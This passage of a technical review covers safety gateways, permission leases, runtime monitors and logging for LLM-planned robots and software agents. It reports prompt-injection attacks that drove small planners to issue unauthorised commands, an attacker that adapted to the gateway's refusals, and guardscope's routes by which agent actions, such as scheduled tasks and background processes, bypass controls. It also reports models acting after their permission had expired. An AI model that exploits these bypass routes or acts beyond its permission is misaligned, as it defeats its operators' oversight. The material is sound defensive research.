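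*ETA* (2026), a design for agents that control robots, builds the check into the sequence of actions. The agent may take only one action that changes the world at a time, and it must get a new observation before any action that depends on the result of an earlier one. If observation fails repeatedly, the system stops instead of relying on an old observation.

ADF-EA keeps two records. The first contains the planner's current plan, which the model may revise at any time. The second contains what the evidence has confirmed, what remains unresolved, and how many attempts are left. The model cannot change the second record by rewriting its plan or reporting a step complete.

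Suppose a household robot has to open a cabinet, put a cup inside and close the door. If a reading shows that the door did not open and the rules for that skill allow a retry, the robot may try again. If the door opened and somebody then closed it, the robot may reopen it. ADF-EA counts this as a repair, not as a failure of the first opening. If the robot put the cup down but has no reading to confirm it, it may only look again or stop, because a second attempt might knock over a cup that is already there.

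Li and colleagues prove that better software cannot always resolve this last case. Suppose an agent orders a tablet from a machine that drops one into a tray and cannot recognise a repeated order, and the reply is lost. A second order doubles the dose if the first tablet fell, but the patient gets nothing without a second order if it didn't. When every available observation is the same in both cases, no program can guarantee that it will avoid a double dose, eventually deliver the tablet, and never report a delivery that did not happen. The designer has to add information, perhaps with a scale under the tray, or use a machine that ignores a repeated order number.

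Li and colleagues tested ADF-EA, without a language model, on 17 situations in a simple simulator, with faults such as an old reading, a reading of the wrong object, or a lost reply. The task could properly be completed in 14 of them, and the right response in the other three was to stop. They sent the same requests through ADF-EA, through their own reproductions of two published checking methods, and directly to the devices.

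| Method | Completed with valid evidence, of 14 | Reported complete with the goal unmet, of 17 | Calls that broke a rule | Improper repeats among those calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADF-EA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ToolGate | 9 | 0 | 10 | 7 |
| Verified Tool Calls | 12 | 1 | 14 | 11 |
| No checks | 11 | 2 | 14 | 10 |

The comparison favours ADF-EA because many of the faults test distinctions it was built to make, such as a limit on attempts that still applies after the plan changes. The other two methods were not designed to enforce all of these. In a separate test of six new task arrangements, ADF-EA completed five and the other methods each completed all six. ADF-EA failed the remaining one because it required an action to establish a fact that was already true.

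Li and colleagues also ran six household episodes with a language model choosing the actions. In three, the simulator closed a container after the robot had opened it, and the robot reopened it and finished the job. In the other three, the robot put the object inside, but the confirming reading never became available. Across those three episodes, the model made four requests to repeat the action. ADF-EA refused them all, and the model eventually stopped with the container still open. That result is reasonable for a soap bottle in a cabinet, but if a robot might leave a medicine cupboard open, its designer would need to name a person for it to call.

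### Judging success from pictures

To check a skill against specific measurements, someone has to write a rule for that skill. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, could judge many skills from a description of what success looks like. *FRAMES* (Periasami, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.4-mini and a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid robot. About once a second, the model compares three current camera views with the same views from the start of the skill, and classifies the skill as in progress, successful or failed. If the model classifies the skill as failed, the skill is stopped.

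In the test, a person operated the robot remotely through 50 successful and 50 failed attempts at five tasks. The monitor detected 48 of the failures and accepted 46 of the successes. It made no errors when the robot dropped a box or lifted one of the wrong colour. It missed two failed grasps that left the box on the table, classifying them as still in progress. It mistook three safe approaches for collisions because the robot's hands looked close to the box, and it rejected one correct placement because the robot still seemed to be holding the box.

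Most of these errors concern contact, which is easier to measure than to see. But the monitor had measurements, including the robot's position and the contacts and forces between objects, so the result does not show how well a model would do from images alone. The wrong-colour task comes closest to testing that, because the monitor had no names or positions for the boxes and had to tell them apart by sight.

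When failures are rare, most of the monitor's alarms can be false. If 50 of every 1,000 actions failed, and the monitor missed 4% of failures and rejected 8% of successes, as it did here, it would catch 48 failures, miss 2, and raise 76 false alarms. With 50 trials of each kind, the true error rates could be several percentage points higher or lower. Periasami and colleagues have not yet reported results for the complete system, in which the robot tries to recover after an alarm.

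The lunar rover's 0.26% comes from different tasks and excludes cases where the program returned no verdict, so it does not show that instruments are thirty times better than a model. The rover's program can also return "unverified", which the FRAMES monitor cannot do once a skill has ended. It seems sensible to use a gripper sensor to check whether the robot is holding something and a camera to identify it. For an irreversible skill, a camera image that looks right should not override a conflicting measurement.

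### Deceived and misplaced sensors

Every check so far assumes that the reading is roughly true. If someone steals the resident's phone and stands near the door with it, the gateway receives a recent reading from an accepted source and unlocks. Zhan and colleagues list this among the attacks their system cannot stop, along with relayed radio signals and replayed camera footage. Readings can also mislead without an attacker. If a resident goes out without their phone, the gateway receives the same evidence that they are near the door, and a camera installed facing the neighbour's path may show a person at the wrong door.

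One proposed remedy is sensor attestation, in which a device proves its identity and that it is running the expected software. This helps against forged readings but not against a stolen phone, because the phone is still the genuine device and reports its actual position.

A system can also require different kinds of sensor to agree. The front-door policy accepts a phone, a camera or a button, so an intruder can choose whichever is easiest to fool. Requiring both the phone and the camera would make deception harder but cause more false denials. If each is unavailable 5% of the time, independently of the other, the required evidence is missing 0.25% of the time under a rule that accepts either one, and almost 10% of the time under a rule that needs both. The householder might accept the extra denials at night but not during the day.

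The sensors also need to fail for different reasons. Three readings from a thermometer that has slipped out of place will agree and all be wrong. Two cameras facing the same low sun may miss the same obstacle. Scanning a marker fixed to the desk at Station 101 would give the hospital robot a useful second check on its position, because an error in the robot's map would not affect the marker.

Huang and colleagues measured how well their mixed rule tolerated sensor errors. In the detailed simulation, 0.72% of sensor readings were wrong, ranging from 0.57% for label readings to 4.7% for the sensor that detects whether the gripper is holding something. In the simplified trials, they saw no hazardous actions with error rates up to 2%, two in 1,000 trials at 5%, and four in 1,000 at 10%. These errors were random and independent, so most fell on readings that did not matter. The results are therefore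 weak evidence of how the rule would perform against an attacker, who would target the one reading that did matter.

For irreversible actions, Huang and colleagues suggest adding views from several angles and independent hardware interlocks. On the rover, an interlock might be a latch that holds each module in place while its unit has power. The latch does not depend on the telemetry, so it would prevent the damage even if the telemetry wrongly showed the unit was off.

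## Keeping permission valid while the machine moves

An excavator can take more than 17 seconds to swing a full bucket to a dumping site and empty it, and the operator may close the site at any point during that time. The checks described so far mostly establish permission only at one moment, just before a skill starts. For a long skill, the gateway has to check permission again when it releases the motion, then keep checking while the machine moves. It also needs a safe way to stop the machine if permission ends.

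Heydari Shahna and colleagues built such a system for a simulated 30-tonne excavator. Their study is the main example here because it follows a permission from approval to where the soil lands.

### The gap between check and use

Software agents already have this problem. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examined 66 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks that need at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, a later call relied on information from an earlier call that could change in between, such as a free calendar slot.

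When the researchers rewrote users' requests to discourage plans with a gap between the check and the action, the number of such plans fell only from 55 to 53. Merging the check and the action into one tool worked better. It cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 because the model no longer had to interpret the result of the check before calling the action.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) closes the gap between checking permission and making a change by having the service do both in one indivisible step. The study also tested whether models detect that a permission has ended. Five models carried out service tasks under prompts that stated the permission rule, and the facts that permission depended on changed partway through. Without a notice that permission had ended, all five usually made unauthorised changes, even when they had a tool that would have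 revealed the problem. A timely notice prevented nearly all of these changes by the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, but fewer by Qwen and Gemma. Telling the planner that its permission has ended is therefore worthwhile, but the gateway can't rely on the planner to stop.

A gateway can also wrongly allow an action by combining parts of different approvals. In one of Santos-Grueiro's examples, approval 3 covers version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and its owner grants approval 4 for the new version and then withdraws it. If a program checks separately that some approval is live and that some approval names the current version, approval 3 passes the first check and approval 4 passes the second. The program then allows the change, although no live approval covers version 8. A robot's gateway could make the same mistake by taking the destination from one mission and the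 expiry time from another.

These remedies suit changes that happen all at once, such as updating a ticket. A bucket of soil takes several seconds to empty, so a check at the start can't confirm that the action will remain permitted until the bucket is empty.

### Approval and dispatch

If a proposed dump passes the permission and physical checks, the gateway issues a lease and seals it with a secret key so that any alteration can be detected. The lease contains fingerprints of the action, the exact motion, the joint positions at approval and the mission contract. It also contains an expiry time, a number that makes it usable only once, and a limit on how far the joints may drift.

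In the tests with a loaded bucket, dispatch came about a second after approval. The gateway then goes through five steps:

1. It verifies that the lease is genuine, unexpired and unused, and that the gateway still has sole control of the route to the actuators.
2. It compares the action, the motion, the recorded starting position and the current mission contract with the fingerprints in the lease.
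3. It repeats the permission check under the current contract.
4. It measures the joints and confirms that they are close enough to where the motion should start.
5. It marks the lease as used, opens a record of the execution and releases the motion.

The gateway does not repeat the physical check on the motion, because the fingerprint shows that the motion has not changed.

During these steps, the gateway holds two locks that prevent anyone from changing the contract or revoking a permission. A revocation therefore takes effect either before the steps begin, in which case the gateway refuses the motion, or after they end, in which case the supervision described below has to detect it.

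### How much drift to allow

The joints of a loaded hydraulic arm will not be in exactly the same position a second after approval. Heydari Shahna and colleagues set the permitted drift from the room that the planned motion leaves before any joint or cylinder reaches its limit. They sample each phase of the motion at 81 points and calculate

ρ = max(0, m − v × Δ ÷ 2),

where m is the smallest value, over all sample points k and cylinders i, of

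Jₖ and Sᵢₖ ÷ ℓᵢₖ.

- Jₖ is the smallest distance, in radians, between any joint and its limit at point k.
- Sᵢₖ is the distance, in metres, between cylinder i and the nearer end of its stroke.
- ℓᵢₖ is roughly how far that cylinder could move, in metres, if every joint moved by one radian. Dividing by it converts the cylinder's spare room into radians.
- v is the fastest joint speed in the motion, and Δ is the longest time between samples.

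The term v × Δ ÷ 2 is needed because a joint may come closer to its limit between two samples than at either one. Every moment is within half an interval of a sample, so the term allows for the furthest a joint could travel in that time.

For example, suppose the tightest joint has 0.12 radians to spare. The tightest cylinder has 0.10 metres to spare and moves 0.5 metres per radian, which gives 0.20 radians, so the joint's smaller margin of 0.12 is used. If the fastest joint moves at 0.3 radians per second and the samples are 0.1 seconds apart, the allowance is 0.015 radians, and ρ is 0.105 radians, or about 6 degrees. Every joint must be within ρ of its planned starting position at dispatch. These numbers are invented, but the study's own tolerances were similar, between 0.096 and 0.115 radians.

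One version of the gateway required the machine's state to be identical instead. It stopped every attack in the main test suite, but it also refused 24 legitimate requests in which the tool tip had moved 4 millimetres, well within the suite's fixed tolerance of 10 millimetres. In the simulations with a loaded bucket, all 52 delayed dispatches showed some drift, though never more than 0.0033 radians, so this rule would have refused them all.

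The formula is limited as a basis for the authority table because it measures room for the machine's joints and cylinders, not room at the dumping site. If the bucket is 8 metres from the centre of rotation, a swing error of 0.105 radians moves it 84 centimetres sideways. The same tolerance applies during the motion, so the bucket could be that far off its planned line without triggering a stop. The designer should therefore keep the approved dumping point well inside the site boundary. The formula also assumes a linear relation between joints and cylinders, which is only approximately true.

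### Testing the gateway

The researchers compared 14 gateway designs on 672 requests, of which 120 were legitimate and 552 were attacks (24 variations on each of 23 kinds). Each test ended when the gateway released or refused a command, so no simulated machine moved.

| Checks in the gateway | Unauthorised dispatches from 552 attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 504 |
| Physical limits | 504 |
| Mission limits | 240 |
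| Mission and physical limits | 240 |
| All checks at approval, but only the lease's authenticity, expiry and single use at dispatch | 120 |
| All checks at both, with an identical state required | 0 |
| All checks at both, with the drift tolerance | 0 |

The highest possible score was 504, because 48 of the attacks either aimed at an authorised but physically hazardous target or tried to write directly to the actuators, which no design allowed. The full method also admitted all 120 legitimate requests.

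The 120 unauthorised dispatches in the fifth row show what happens when a gateway relies on an earlier check. They came from five kinds of attack: revoking the permission after approval, changing the contract, changing the target, and changing the machine's state in two different ways. All 24 variations of each succeeded. The total depends on how many kinds of attack the researchers included, so it does not estimate how often this would happen on a building site.

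Removing parts of the full method let other attacks through. Without the freshness checks, 72 succeeded, and without either the revocation check or the binding to an exact motion, 48 did. In another test, an automated attacker used the gateway's decisions and reasons to revise its requests. It eventually beat every design except those in the last two rows of the table. It failed in all 5,120 attempts against the full method.

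The perfect score has the same limitation as the front-door test results. A separate program did the scoring, but the same researchers chose the rules and the attacks.

Some further tests moved a simulated excavator with an empty bucket, using two physics engines. Each design had 32 runs.

| Checks | Ended at a forbidden target | Physical limits broken | Reached an authorised goal |
|---|---|---|---|
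| None | 8 | 16 | 16 |
| Permission only | 0 | 16 | 24 |
| Physics only | 8 | 0 | 24 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 32 |

Physics checks alone let the machine reach forbidden targets, while permission checks alone let it exceed a speed limit or enter a zone reserved for workers. A gateway that ran both kinds of check allowed none of these violations. A filter that looked for suspicious words in the prompt scored the same as no checks. The counts are less independent than they appear because the researchers reused the same 32 simulations for every design.

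In another 32 attacks, the requested motion was physically possible and within the broad mission, but the approval was no longer valid or covered a different motion. The gateway with only the basic permission and physics checks dispatched all 32, while the full method dispatched none and the machine then completed an authorised task each time.

In tests with a loaded bucket, the design that relied on its earlier checks still dumped the whole load at the site when the site closed half a second after approval. The design with mission and physical limits did the same. It repeated its checks at dispatch, but those checks did not cover revocation. The full method held the load until the site reopened. It also refused a different permitted motion that an attacker presented under the approval for the site, because the motion did not match the lease.

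Language models had only a small part in the study, and none took part in the tests with soil, where scripts supplied the proposals. Two small planners, the 0.5-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, each received 30 ordinary and 30 attacked prompts under two sets of instructions, one of which stressed safety. With no gateway, 29 or 30 of every 30 attacked prompts led to an unauthorised command, so the safety instructions gave almost no protection. The designs that checked permission blocked all of these commands and accepted all the ordinary ones. Larger planners may well follow fewer planted instructions.

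### When the site closes mid-motion

After dispatch, a supervisor checks every 10 milliseconds whether somebody has revoked the permission or it has expired, whether the contract has changed, and whether any joint is more than ρ from its planned position. If any of these is true, the supervisor ends the permission and requests a stop.

The program then calculates a stopping curve for each joint. The curve is a fifth-degree polynomial that starts from the planned position, speed and acceleration at that moment and ends at rest with zero acceleration. The duration and final position determine the rest of the curve. The program tries durations from 0.5 to 8 seconds, in 0.05-second steps, and takes the shortest one that satisfies the limits on joints, cylinders, hydraulic flow and acceleration at 41 sample points. If the bucket would finish tipped too far forward to hold its load, the program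 also curls it back. The machine may resume only under a new lease.

The researchers closed the site at ten different times, from 0.8 to 17.3 seconds after dispatch, in four digging conditions. They compared continuing the motion, freezing the joint targets at their current positions, and the planned stop with and without the curl. The table gives the worst result for each.

| Response to closure | Soil landing in the closed site | Time to settle after a stop in mid-swing | Swing back | Peak swing torque, as a share of the nominal limit |
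|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 1.23 m³ | – | – | – |
| Freeze | 0.24 m³ | 6.3 s | 24.9° | 102% |
| Planned stop without the curl | 0.51 m³ | – | – | – |
| Planned stop with the curl | 0.33 m³ | 2.1 s | 0.05° | 74% |

The bucket began to empty 11.3 seconds after dispatch. With supervision, no soil reached the closed site if the site closed before then. If it closed later, some soil was already in the air and more fell before the bucket stopped. Up to 0.12 cubic metres of soil left the bucket during the planned stop, compared with 0.02 for freezing.

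Freezing therefore dropped less soil, but it strained the machine much more during a swing because the targets stopped at once while the heavy arm kept moving. The swing drive ran at its limit for up to 3.2 seconds, and the arm strayed up to 0.271 radians (about 16 degrees) from its target. The planned stop slowed the target gradually, which kept the arm within 0.003 radians of it.

A designer might use the planned stop during the swing and freeze the arm while the bucket is emptying. The soil figures seem to support this, but Heydari Shahna and colleagues measured strain on the drive only for stops in mid-swing, so the strain from freezing the arm during a dump is unknown.

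The planned stop also needs space. In the longest case, the arm was due to swing another 33 degrees before coming to rest, which is about 4.6 metres for a bucket 8 metres from the centre. The checks on the stopping curve do not account for people or obstacles. If a person steps into the path, a separate safety system has to stop the arm sooner, even though this strains the drive.

*ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a draft from the company Wybe Labs, treats the withdrawal of authority and the physical stop as separate events. The distinction matters when an operator closes a site because somebody is about to walk onto it. The gateway may record the closure within 10 milliseconds, while the arm takes another two seconds to settle. The operator's screen should therefore show the two events separately, and nobody should enter until it shows that the machine is at rest.

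The machine-safety standard IEC 60204-1 classifies stops by what happens to the power. A category 0 stop cuts power immediately, category 1 brakes under power and then cuts it, and category 2 brakes under power and leaves it on. The excavator's planned stop is closest to category 2 because the controller keeps holding the arm in place. A designer would need to know what holds a raised load up without power before choosing category 0.

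The biggest weakness of these results is that the researchers paused the simulated excavator while the program calculated each stop. The calculation took a median of 142 milliseconds, or about 14 supervision periods. A real arm would have kept moving and the bucket would have kept emptying, so more than 0.33 cubic metres might have landed in the closed site. The stopping curve would also have started from a position the arm had already left. The researchers' proof covers this delay only by assuming it has an upper bound.

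The study also assumes that the operator, joint sensors, clocks, motion generator and gateway all work correctly, and that the base of the excavator does not move. If the tracks slip on wet ground, the joint readings can all be right while the bucket is over the wrong place. The simulated soil is also approximate, and nobody has yet repeated the tests on a real excavator. Still, all 96 supervised runs resumed and finished under a new lease after the site reopened, and the supervisor never stopped a permitted motion by mistake.

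### Late commands and lost messages

*NavGPT-3* (Zhou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from a real machine, a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot. A language model plans the route and a smaller model steers. Each permission to move has a version number, which every command must carry. When a laser scanner detects a hazard, the system revokes the permission and raises the number. A filter on the robot should then reject any command with the old number, including one already waiting in a queue or one that a slow model sends later.

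The researchers compared two ways of handling a hazard while the planner and the steering model ran at the same time. One waited for the next regular control step, and the other revoked the permission immediately. They ran 30 trials of each method in each of two tests, one of stopping for an obstacle and one of recovering afterwards.

| Result | Wait for the next step | Revoke immediately |
|---|---|---|
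| Missed stops | 5 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Time to halt, 95th percentile | 1,310 ms | 180 ms |
| Trials in which the robot accepted an outdated command | 6 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Trials in which the robot resumed properly and finished | 20 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

At one metre per second, the difference in halting time adds more than a metre of travel. Zhou and colleagues counted the robot as halted only when a separate measurement showed that its speed had stayed below a threshold for a set time. That is better evidence of a halt than a reply confirming that the robot received the stop command.

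Under its written rule, the filter should accept no outdated commands, but it accepted one in 30 trials, so the running system did not fully match its specification. The excavator gateway has run only in software tests and might show similar faults on real hardware. The Go2 trials concerned obstacles, though, and did not test what happens when an operator withdraws approval.

Both designs depend on receiving the revocation. If the radio link between the operator and the excavator fails, the gateway can keep reading an old contract after the operator has closed the site on a screen. The supervisor's 10 milliseconds start only when the gateway's own records show the closure.

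A system can guard against this by treating a program's permission as lost when the program stops checking in. On Spot, a commercial four-legged robot, a program controlling the robot has to keep renewing its lease. If the renewals stop for long enough, the robot marks the lease as stale and another program can take over, according to Boston Dynamics' *Lease Service*. Spot also has a software stop, which Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* describes as a secondary mechanism, with its own regular signal and timeout. Every program registered for this stop must be checking in before the motors can be powered.

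A lease on Spot determines which program controls the robot, whereas a lease on the excavator permits one particular motion. A machine that several programs can drive may need both kinds of lease. The regular signal that keeps the software stop from triggering should come from the operator's equipment, because a misled planner can still send it. A short timeout limits how long the machine moves without contact but causes more unnecessary stops when the link is poor.

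### Simplex and the excavator

The excavator's supervisor resembles an older design called the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) recounts that engineers first proposed it to test new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update control software while it was running. An advanced controller that nobody has fully verified normally runs the machine, and a monitor switches to a simple, trusted controller when danger approaches. In one aircraft system for avoiding collisions with the ground, the trusted controller performs a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre, according to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021).

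The monitor has to switch to the trusted controller while the machine is still in a recoverable state. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the trusted controller, given the machine's inertia, can keep it within its limits from then on. A common method is to shrink the set of recoverable states by a margin based on the fastest rate of change and the length of a time step, then switch as soon as the machine leaves the smaller set. The term v × Δ ÷ 2 in the drift formula is a similar precaution.

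The excavator differs from most Simplex systems in that closing a dumping site can trigger the switch. The closure does not change the machine's position, speed or load, so a monitor that reads only those would let the dump continue. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds the same gap in work on cars, which has concentrated on avoiding collisions and staying on the road. It proposes also checking whether a command keeps the car out of restricted regions and leaves it able to complete its mission.

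Simplex has a stronger fallback. In the classic design, the designers prove beforehand that the trusted controller can keep the system safe from any recoverable state. The excavator looks for a way to stop only after the permission has ended, and that search could fail. It succeeded every time in the tests, but the proof for the excavator does not guarantee that a way to stop exists.

Later versions of Simplex suggest a remedy. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the advance proof with checks while the machine is running, because many controllers that work well are hard to verify beforehand. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes another approach, in which the system can return at any time to the safe trajectory it computed most recently.

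The excavator could prepare its stops before dispatch. Each stop starts from the planned position, speed and acceleration, which are known once the gateway has approved the motion. For a 20-second motion, the program could calculate a stop for every twentieth of a second, or 400 in all. At 142 milliseconds each, this would take about 57 seconds on one processor and less on several. The arm would then wait at most 50 milliseconds for a stop to begin, and the gateway could refuse the motion if any of those points had no feasible stop. This suggestion follows from the published design and would need testing on a machine that keeps moving.

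Simplex also appeals to designers because they can change the advanced controller without repeating the whole safety argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) applies this reasoning to language-model planners, but warns that a widely used way of certifying such systems violates its own assumptions. On the excavator, the safety argument would still hold with a new planner but not with a new motion generator, because the gateway's guarantees assume that the generator works correctly.

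## Detecting, recording and testing for violations

Suppose the hospital robot's planner requests a drive to Station 103 at 14:02, and the gateway rejects the request. At 14:10 the robot is driving down the public corridor, as its mission permits, when a faulty wheel controller takes it to 1.1 metres per second, above its limit of 0.8. At 14:20 it enters a private office because a technician's laptop, still plugged into the service port, has sent a command directly to the wheels.

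The request for Station 103 is an attempted violation, and the gateway's log is enough to find it. The trip into the office is an executed violation that does not appear in that log. The speeding is harder to classify because the table permitted the call, so the call was not a violation, but the motion then drifted outside the permission's limits.

*Author's illustration*

| Event | Example | What detects it |
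|---|---|---|
| Refused attempt | Request to drive to Station 103 | The gateway's log |
| Executed violation that the gateway admitted by mistake | Release of a package to a nurse who is off duty | A second program that replays logged requests and readings against the table |
| Executed violation that bypassed the gateway | Command from the service port | A comparison of the motors' records with the gateway's log |
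| Permitted action that drifts out of bounds | Driving at 1.1 m/s | A monitor that reads the sensors during the motion |

Replaying the log finds faults in the gateway's program but not in the table. If the table wrongly lets any nurse open the compartment, the second program will also mark the release as permitted.

### A monitor that runs during the action

In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin and colleagues compared methods that check an action only before it starts with one that keeps monitoring until it finishes. They simulated an arm on a mobile base with six skills in four settings, ranging from a relaxed simulation to a space shared with people. Each method had 1,000 trials. In half, the agent requested something it had no permission for, such as entry to a forbidden zone. In the other half, a permitted action ran into one of six problems: too much force, too much speed, too many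 retries, failing to achieve its result, entering a forbidden zone, or a person coming too close. A separate experiment tested recovery from failures such as a missed grasp or a blocked path.

Two of the methods imitate AutoRT and RoboGuard, which check proposals only before they are carried out. The full framework uses the same checks and adds the monitor and a program that manages recovery.

| Method | Unauthorised requests intercepted | Problems detected during the action | Failures recovered from |
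|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | 0% | 33.4% |
| Fixed rules beforehand | 59.5% | 0% | 46.0% |
| Checks inside each skill | 59.5% | 35.1% | 58.0% |
| AutoRT-style filter | 96.2% | 0% | 32.0% |
| RoboGuard-style filter | 96.2% | 0% | 38.3% |
| Full framework | 96.2% | 61.3% | 90.7% |

The three best methods intercepted the same share of unauthorised requests because they ran the same rules. In the pooled counts, the framework let through 17 of 507 unauthorised requests and refused none of the 493 legitimate ones. Qin and colleagues also prove that no command can reach the hardware without passing both of the framework's advance checks. The proof does not show that the checks decide correctly, and the 17 unauthorised requests passed both.

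The filters' zeros follow from their design, since a check that has finished cannot detect anything later. The main result is therefore the 61.3%, and the simulator's settings largely determine it.

### How far the settings determine the figures

The simulated monitor does not have to work out from noisy sensor data whether something has gone wrong. When a problem occurs, the simulator makes the monitor detect it with a preset probability. The expected detection rate is therefore

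w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄,

where each s is the detection probability in one setting and each w is the share of trials in that setting. The probabilities were 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, each with a quarter of the trials, so the formula gives 60%. Qin and colleagues observed 61.3%. They suggest that the small excess arose because the monitor sometimes had a second chance to detect the same problem.

The simulated monitor detected 69.7% of the cases in which the agent exceeded its retry limit. A program that counts retries would detect all of them, because this requires only addition.

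The monitor did worst with people, detecting 24.8% of those who came too close. It checks for people only when the detection probability is above 0.7, which was true only in the shared space. A real hospital robot should always keep this check on, since a person can step into any corridor.

The paper's other main figure is the share of problems in which the robot carried on unsafely, which fell from 100% to 22.2%. This is hard to reconcile with the detection rate, because if the monitor missed 38.7% of the problems, the robot should have carried on through all of those.

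The missing cases seem to be mostly people. Qin and colleagues repeated the trials with a single detection probability in every setting:

| Detection probability | Detected | Carried on unsafely | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 79.6% | 79.6% |
| 0.2 | 16.5% | 63.1% | 79.6% |
| 0.5 | 39.6% | 40.0% | 79.6% |
| 0.6 | 46.9% | 32.7% | 79.6% |
| 0.8 | 77.8% | 18.6% | 96.4% |
| 1.0 | 96.4% | 0% | 96.4% |

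The last column is not in the published table. The sum jumps by 16.8 percentage points between 0.6 and 0.8, where the monitor starts checking for people, and about one in six of the problems involved a person. The study apparently did not count a missed person as unsafe continuation when the monitor was not checking for people.

Qin and colleagues made no such allowance for the methods without a monitor. With the detection probability at 0, the rate of unsafe continuation was 79.6%. When they removed the monitor, it was 100%, although a monitor that detects nothing should make no difference. If all the methods were treated equally, the reduction would be from 100% to about 39%. That is still a large improvement, but it reflects the chosen probabilities and is little evidence of how well a real monitor would perform.

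### The cost of a sensitive monitor

Qin and colleagues explain the lower probabilities as a trade-off, because a more sensitive monitor raises more false alarms and interrupts more legitimate work. This is very plausible, but they did not measure false alarms at any sensitivity. In their table, the highest sensitivity has the fewest unsafe continuations and a recovery rate at least as good as the others, so a reader with only those results would always choose it.

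Suppose a monitor checks the hospital robot's speed ten times a second, and noise pushes one reading in 10,000 over the limit when the true speed is within it. The robot will stop unnecessarily about once every 17 minutes of driving. If the monitor waits for three high readings in a row, and the errors are independent, false stops become very rare. But a real violation will trigger the alarm a fifth of a second later, during which the robot travels 22 centimetres at 1.1 metres per second.

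Repeated checks can catch what a single check misses. If a monitor has a 60% chance of detecting a problem at each check, its chance over three checks is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which they may not be. A loose wheel sensor may give wrong readings for a full minute, and a camera blocked by a trolley misses the same person every time.

How sensitive a violation detector should be depends on the consequences of stopping and of missing a violation. A delivery robot in an empty corridor loses a few seconds by stopping. Stopping an arm that is holding a full container may spill the contents, so its designer has more reason to make the arm slow down and take another reading first.

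### Actions that never reach the gateway

The trip into the private office is a different problem. The command never passed through the gateway, so neither a better rule nor a more sensitive monitor there would have caught it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) measures this kind of gap for software agents. It lists 15 routes by which an agent's action can take effect and eight arrangements of controls, ranging from none to a control in the kernel, the core of the operating system.

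To test an arrangement, they ran a scripted set of 15 actions and compared the control's log with an independent record of what the kernel did. An action counted as *checked* if it reached the control, *bypassed* if it took effect without reaching it, and *prevented* if something else blocked it, such as a rule closing the network.

Seven of the 15 actions were tool calls, and the other eight wrote files, started programs, opened network connections or read credentials. A gateway in front of the tool servers checked only the tool calls that went over the network. Controls inside the agent's software checked all seven tool calls but none of the other actions. A control in the kernel checked seven of the other eight actions but none of the tool calls. A control in the agent's software and one in the kernel would together have covered 14 of the 15 actions, but Toyoda and colleagues did not run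 that combination.

The actions used only four of the 15 routes, and the results for the others come from analysis. According to that analysis, five routes bypass every control above the kernel. One is a background process that keeps running after the call that started it has ended, and another is a task that the agent hands to a scheduler. A robot could have the same gap if one of its skills can schedule a movement for later. If the agent scheduled a movement at noon for three o'clock, the gateway would check the request at noon but not the movement at three, when the mission may have expired.

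"Checked" also means only that the action reached the control, which may then have made the wrong decision.

The method should also work for robots, with the motor drives in place of the kernel. A drive can record every movement, whatever caused it. A program then matches each movement with a request that the gateway admitted, and any unmatched movement has bypassed the gateway. This would have detected the trip into the office within seconds, if the drive's record did not pass through software that a bypass could alter.

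Two smaller practices from the study are also worth copying. Before each measurement, Toyoda and colleagues sent a request that the policy had to refuse, and started only after the refusal appeared in the log. A hospital could run the same test every morning with a request to drive to a room that does not exist. They also checked the kernel's record to confirm that the refused action was absent, rather than treating the logged refusal as proof that nothing had happened.

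### What a log entry has to hold

Suppose the robot reaches Station 101 and the planner asks it to release the package to a nurse whose shift has ended. A useful record of the refusal would look like this:

*Author's illustration*

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Request | Number 4183, 14:21:07, release(package 7, Nurse Lee) |
| Principal | The planner, using the authority of the holder of badge 2209 |
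| Rule | The row for release in version 12 of the table |
| Reading | Badge 2209, read 1.3 seconds ago; duty list shows off duty since 14:00 |
| Decision | Refused: recipient not on duty |
| Effect | Latch sensor shows the compartment still locked at 14:21:08 |

The log entry needs the rule's version number because the table may change later, and an investigator has to know which version applied. It also needs the actual reading that the rule checked. If a nurse's request was denied and the entry held only "condition failed", nobody could tell whether the nurse was off duty or the duty list was out of date. If the list was out of date, the nurse was wrongly denied, and the list needs to be corrected, not the rule.

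The front-door gateway writes records of this kind. Zhan and colleagues sent it 832 test requests, and its records listed exactly the right conditions every time, including for requests with several faults.

Admitted requests need log entries as full as those for refused requests, because only admitted requests move anything. The system should log the decision before the action and the effect afterwards, in two linked entries. If the effect entry is missing, the robot, the sensor or the link failed after the decision was logged. The effect has to come from a sensor, and the planner's own report should be recorded only as a claim.

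For longer actions, Qin and colleagues also record the monitor's alerts, each recovery attempt, and any human intervention. If a person approved the action, the entry should include what that person was shown, because approving "continue delivery" means little if the new destination wasn't on the screen.

These logs can be sensitive. A year of log entries for a front door shows when the house is usually empty, so the log needs its own short list of people who may read it.

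### Making tampering visible

Somebody who has misused the robot may try to change the record afterwards. A *hash chain* makes this easier to detect. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any text into a short fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. Each entry's fingerprint covers both the entry and the fingerprint before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ).

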